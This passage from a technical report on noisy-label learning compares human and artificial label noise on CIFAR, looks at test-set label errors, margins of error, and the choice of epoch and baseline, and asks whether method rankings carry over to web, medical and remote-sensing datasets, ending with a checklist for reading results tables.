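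The human errors in CIFAR-100 differ from the usual artificial ones. Standard asymmetric noise keeps every error within a superclass, but almost two thirds of the human errors cross the boundaries of the similar groups used in CIFAR-100N. Workers chose "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has 500 images. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was a wrong class, whereas most methods without trusted labels assume that the most common answer is correct. Some of the errors are also debatable. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

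Wei and colleagues tested whether human labeling errors depend on the image. They divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images and compared how often each group received each label. The frequencies were nearly the same in all five groups for artificial noise with the same average transition matrix, but clearly different for the human labels. Their significance test rejects equal frequencies with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test treats ten repeated measurements on the same images as independent, but the differences are also clear in their plots.

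They then trained a ResNet-34 on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same matrix. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. Each artificial-noise figure is the accuracy on human labels plus the published gap. CAL is a method designed for instance-dependent noise, and Co-teaching+ is a later version of Co-teaching.

| Method | CIFAR-10, worst human labels | CIFAR-10, artificial, same matrix | CIFAR-100, human labels | CIFAR-100, artificial, same matrix |
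|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | 85.9 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| CAL | 85.4 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 92.9 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with artificial, class-dependent noise, the first four methods are within about a point of each other, and Co-teaching+ and CAL look slightly worse than plain training. With human labels, CAL beats plain training by almost eight points. A test with class-dependent noise alone would therefore have hidden the benefit of both methods. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of noise give nearly the same results, perhaps because a class-dependent matrix with a hundred classes already captures more of the confusion between similar images.

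Rankings also change between the two human-labelled datasets. CORES*, which filters out suspect images during training, came third of 14 methods on the worst CIFAR-10 labels, with 91.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 55.7%, about the same as plain cross-entropy. DivideMix, PES and ELR+ were more consistent, taking the top three places on CIFAR-100 and three of the top four on CIFAR-10. DivideMix and ELR+ both train two networks and blend images, so their lead doesn't come only from how they handle wrong labels.

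### Errors in the test labels

The test labels also contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a network's predictions to flag suspicious test labels, then showed each flagged image to five workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

| Test set (10,000 images) | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Workers agreed on another class | Workers reached no agreement | Both classes present, or neither |
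|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (0.54%) | 18 | 32 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 (5.85%) | 318 | 210 | 57 |

These error rates are lower bounds because workers reviewed only the flagged images. On ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged images and found problems in 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. Northcutt and colleagues did not repeat this check on CIFAR.

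A later count of label errors in CIFAR-10 is slightly higher. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for every test image, and found that the official label differs from the most common vote for 0.8% of images. The two counts define an error differently, and 50 people can misread a blurry 32-by-32-pixel picture, so the true number remains uncertain.

Even a small share of wrong test labels matters once accuracy is high. A network with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 misses 400 test images, and if 80 labels are wrong, up to a fifth of those misses may be correct answers. On CIFAR-100, a method with 80% accuracy misses 2,000 images, of which up to 585 may have a doubtful label. Guo also found that images that many classifiers miss are disproportionately mislabelled. Among the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group missed, 61% of those with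 a clear verdict were mislabelled, compared with 11% of the whole set. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels were more concentrated in the commonly missed images than the ImageNet pattern predicted.

Some test images have more than one right answer. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, give the example of a CIFAR-100 picture labelled "forest" that clearly shows a man and a boy, which are also CIFAR-100 classes. They propose replacing such single labels with a probability for each class, calculated by combining the answers of models and human annotators.

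Label errors in the test set don't seem to change the ranking of ordinary classifiers much. Northcutt and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers ranked largely the same after the labels were corrected. On the mislabelled images alone, the order changed drastically, because larger networks tended to reproduce the original label errors. The same happened with 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They calculated that VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by five percentage points. But the CIFAR-10 result rests on only 18 images with a clear alternative label.

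The training labels went through the same original checks as the test labels and probably contain errors at a similar rate. If so, several per cent of the training labels in a "noise-free" CIFAR-100 experiment are wrong, and a "clean set" of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images has around 60 doubtful labels.

### How much of a difference is chance?

A test set is a sample, so an accuracy measured on it has a margin of error. For accuracy p on 10,000 images, the 95% margin is

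1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10,000).

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, which gives a measured accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points at 95% accuracy, 0.8 at 75% and 1.0 at 60%. If two methods were tested on separate test sets of this size, the margin for their difference would be about 1.4 times as large.

Two methods tested on the same images can be compared more precisely, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose one method is right on 200 images that the other misses, and wrong on 150 that the other gets right. Its lead is 50 images, or 0.5 points, which is larger than the margin of error of about 1.96 × √(200 + 150) = 37 images, or 0.37 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of 0.6 points, which is larger than the lead. Readers need both methods' predictions on each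 image to do the more precise calculation, and a results table gives only the totals.

Results also vary between training runs, because each run starts from different random weights and processes the images in a different order. Over five runs on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.4 points for DivideMix and 1.6 for ELR+. PLReMix's lead of 0.1 points over UniCon on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise amounts to ten test images and could easily be due to chance. Its lead of almost two points over DivideMix at 80% noise is too large to be sampling error alone.

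### Which epoch, which settings and which baseline

Networks trained on noisy labels usually get worse late in training, so the choice of epoch can matter more than the choice of method. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, using their LNMBench benchmark. They reported three accuracies for each method: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the accuracy at the epoch that scored best on a noisy validation set, and the average over the last few epochs. The table shows their results on PathMNIST, microscope images of nine types of tissue, with 20% symmetric noise. VolMinNet estimates a transition matrix, and SCE adds reversed cross-entropy to the usual cross-entropy.

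| Method | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.4 | 91.3 | 84.0 |
| VolMinNet | 96.2 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| SCE | 94.9 | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Co-teaching | 93.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| DivideMix | 95.8 | 93.9 | 91.4 |

VolMinNet ranks first by its best epoch and fourth by its last epochs. DivideMix leads plain cross-entropy by 1.4 points in the best-epoch column and by 7.4 in the last-epochs column. Picking the best epoch requires the correct test labels, so nobody could do it in practice, while the last epochs understate the performance of a method that a practitioner would stop early. The middle column, where the epoch is chosen on noisy labels, is the fairest guide. With 50% symmetric noise, choosing the epoch this way lowered plain cross-entropy's score by less than a point. But it lowered Co-teaching's score by 11 points on DRTiD, a set of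 retinal photographs with only 400 noisy validation images.

Herde, Lührs and Huseljic (2025) point out in *crowd-hpo* that studies of labels from crowd workers usually either keep a method's default settings, which makes it look worse than it is, or tune them on true labels, which users seldom have. In their experiments, criteria that use only noisy validation labels also selected good settings. Papers that tune their own method on clean labels but leave competing methods at their defaults have both problems.

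Some methods also need the noise rate as an input, which the experimenter can supply in a CIFAR experiment. Ma and colleagues gave the true rate to Co-teaching and three related methods. Outside such experiments, the rate has to be estimated. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, tested three label-cleaning methods that also estimate the noise rate. The average relative errors of these estimates were between 6% and 12% on one dataset and between 16% and 51% on another. Sheng (2025), in *CA2C*, proposes a method that does not need the noise rate in advance.

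Differences in network and training recipe can change accuracy more than the choice of method does. For plain cross-entropy on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, *Drainage* (Taha, Montavon and Körber, 2025) reports 76.9% accuracy with an eight-layer network, Wei and colleagues report 77.7% with a ResNet-34, and Fan and Li report 83.3% with a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100N, Taha and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both used a ResNet-34, but their cross-entropy baselines reached 48.2% and 55.5% respectively. Taha and colleagues' own method reached 57.8%, which is 9.6 points above their baseline but only 2.3 above Wei and colleagues', so a table that took its baseline from the other paper would make the gain look much smaller. The comparison within *Drainage* is more trustworthy, though Taha and colleagues say they lacked the means to tune three of the rival methods on Clothing1M.

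Pretraining on outside data, the source of DINOv2's lead on CIFAR-100N, makes comparisons even harder because the pretraining data may include the test images. CIFAR's images came from web searches, so a large collection of web images could contain the originals. A model pretrained without labels would then have been trained on the test images but not their classes, while a model pretrained on captioned images might also have learned something about the classes. The most reliable check is to repeat the experiment with features learned only from the CIFAR training images.

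### Clothing1M and WebVision

Clothing1M and WebVision contain real label errors from the web. Xiao and colleagues built Clothing1M from shop photographs, and it has a separate test set of about 10,000 images with verified labels. WebVision has more than 2.4 million images found by searching for the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Researchers usually train on a "mini" version with the first 50 classes and test on the validation images of both WebVision and ImageNet. Taha and colleagues put the noise rate of the mini version at 20%.

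Taha and colleagues ran seven losses on all of these datasets, so their results are a useful test of whether CIFAR rankings carry over. Their own loss, Drainage, gives the network an extra output that can absorb probability when an image doesn't clearly fit its label. The three losses above it in the table combine or modify robust losses in other ways. Figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Loss | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N | Mini WebVision | ImageNet, same 50 classes | Clothing1M |
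|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 56.3 | 67.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 81.7 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 55.0 | 68.1 |
| SCE | 73.4 | 48.5 | 65.5 | 60.8 | 68.0 |
| Asymmetric loss | 80.1 | 55.3 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.9 |
| Active passive loss | 79.8 | 54.6 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 68.7 |
| Active negative loss | 80.5 | 56.6 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Drainage | 79.9 | 57.8 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 70.4 |

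Generalised cross-entropy is the best loss on CIFAR-10N but the worst on WebVision, behind even plain cross-entropy. The rank correlation between the order of the losses on CIFAR-10N and on WebVision is 0.04, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Between CIFAR-100N and WebVision it is 0.82. The correlation with Clothing1M is 0.36 for CIFAR-10N and 0.89 for CIFAR-100N. In this study, the order on CIFAR-100 was therefore much closer to the order on the web datasets than the order on CIFAR-10 was. That may be because CIFAR-100, like the web datasets, has more easily confused classes, or because Taha and colleagues used a larger network on it. These correlations are uncertain because the study compares only seven losses, and six of them are within about a point of each other on Clothing1M.

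Web datasets contain real labelling errors, but their test labels are less reliable than CIFAR-10's. According to one careful relabelling that Guo uses, 11.1% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. The 50 classes also have only 2,500 ImageNet validation images between them, so an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of almost two points. On Clothing1M, papers commonly start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and some use thousands of clean labels that others leave out.

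A similar finding comes from a neighbouring field, the detection of images that belong to none of the training classes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (*International Journal of Computer Vision*, 2024), Wang, Vaze and Han found that the best method on the standard benchmarks struggled when tested at a larger scale. They did not study label noise, but their result shows that a ranking on small benchmarks can fail to hold.

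### Medical and remote-sensing images

LNMBench gives the clearest case of method rankings that don't carry over. Ma and colleagues compared ten methods against plain cross-entropy on seven medical datasets, using a ResNet-50 and three runs per setting. Four datasets had artificial noise, and the other three had errors from clinical practice. In DRTiD, for example, community health workers graded the retinal photographs and experts supplied the correct grades. The table gives results, in per cent, under artificial image-dependent noise and under these real errors, at the epoch chosen on noisy validation labels. CDR restricts updates of the weights that seem to fit noise, and DISC sorts and relabels images during training.

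| Method | PathMNIST, 50% artificial | DRTiD, retina | Kaggle DR+, retina | CheXpert, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 34.3 |
| SCE | 90.4 | 55.1 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| CDR | 81.7 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 35.8 |
| Co-teaching | 89.6 | 36.9 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| DISC | 84.1 | 44.3 | 53.9 | 33.6 |
| DivideMix | 88.4 | 52.7 | 67.4 | 33.6 |

All five methods beat cross-entropy by 5 to 14 points on the artificial noise, but trail it by 4 to 22 points on the clinical dataset DRTiD. DRTiD has only 1,100 test images, so its margin of error is about three points, which is too small to explain most of those gaps. On the other two clinical datasets, some methods beat cross-entropy, but by four points at most.

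Unequal class sizes explain much of the failure of methods that sort images by loss. Mislabelled images tend to have high losses, but so do correctly labelled images of rare diseases, because the network has seen few examples of them. On a set of skin photographs with only 20% artificial noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and then scored zero on both. On DRTiD, DISC did well on the healthy class but scored close to zero on the others. Tests on CIFAR can't reveal this weakness, because all its classes are the same size.

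Ma and colleagues confirmed the role of class imbalance by removing images from PathMNIST until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% noise, DISC's overall accuracy was still three points higher than cross-entropy's, but it did worse on the rare classes, which overall accuracy alone would not have shown. When they gave DISC a separate confidence threshold for each class, along with two smaller changes, its accuracy on DRTiD rose from 44.3% to 58.2%, still slightly below that of plain cross-entropy.

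Kröber and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer by adding CIFAR-style artificial label noise, at levels of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, to two datasets of overhead land images, UCMerced and EuroSAT. For each of three methods, they removed the images it flagged and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. TopoFilter flags images outside the main cluster of their class, AuM averages the network's margin in favour of the recorded label over the course of training, and confident learning is the method Northcutt and colleagues used to flag test labels.

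Cleaning raised test accuracy by an average of 2.6 points at 10% noise, 11.2 at 30%, 15.5 at 50% and 4.1 at 70%, but no method was reliably the best. TopoFilter came first in 11 of 24 settings and last in 9, and AuM often had the highest precision on UCMerced and the lowest on EuroSAT. Finding wrong labels well didn't guarantee a better classifier. At 70% noise, TopoFilter and AuM caught most of the wrong labels but discarded so many correct ones that, in some cases, less than a tenth of the training images remained, and accuracy fell. EuroSAT's test set had only about 270 images in this study, so small differences there are uncertain. The artificial errors also did not depend on the image.

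CIFAR rankings therefore carry over only partly to other datasets. A method that is far ahead on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-N has a good chance of helping with other everyday photographs in classes of similar size. The order of methods with similar scores doesn't carry over, and on data with rare classes and clinical labeling errors, a method that does best on artificial noise can do worse than training without any noise-handling method. Neither LNMBench nor the remote-sensing study includes a contrastive or meta-learning method, so there is no comparable test of the two kinds of method this report covers.

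### A checklist for reading a CIFAR results table

1. Work out the real noise rate from the corruption recipe, because on CIFAR-10 it can be lower than the stated one.
2. Look for a column with human labels or artificial image-dependent noise. Without one, the table covers only errors that ignore the picture.
3. Turn each lead into images. A lead of 0.3 points is 30 test images, and at 95% accuracy it needs support from repeated runs.
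4. Find out which epoch the scores come from. If a paper gives both the best and the last epoch, a large gap between them means that the method still memorises wrong labels.
5. Ask which labels the researchers used to choose the settings, and whether they tuned the rival methods with equal care.
6. List everything each method received besides the noisy labels, such as the noise rate, outside pretraining or the clean labels that many meta-learning methods use.
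7. Compare the plain cross-entropy row with other papers. If it is several points lower than usual for the same labels and network, part of the reported gain may come from a weak baseline.
8. Check whether the researchers ran the rival methods themselves or copied the scores, and whether every row uses the same network.
9. Give more weight to CIFAR-100 than to CIFAR-10 if the intended use has many similar classes.
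10. If the intended use has rare classes, look for accuracy per class on an unbalanced dataset, which the standard CIFAR tables can't provide.
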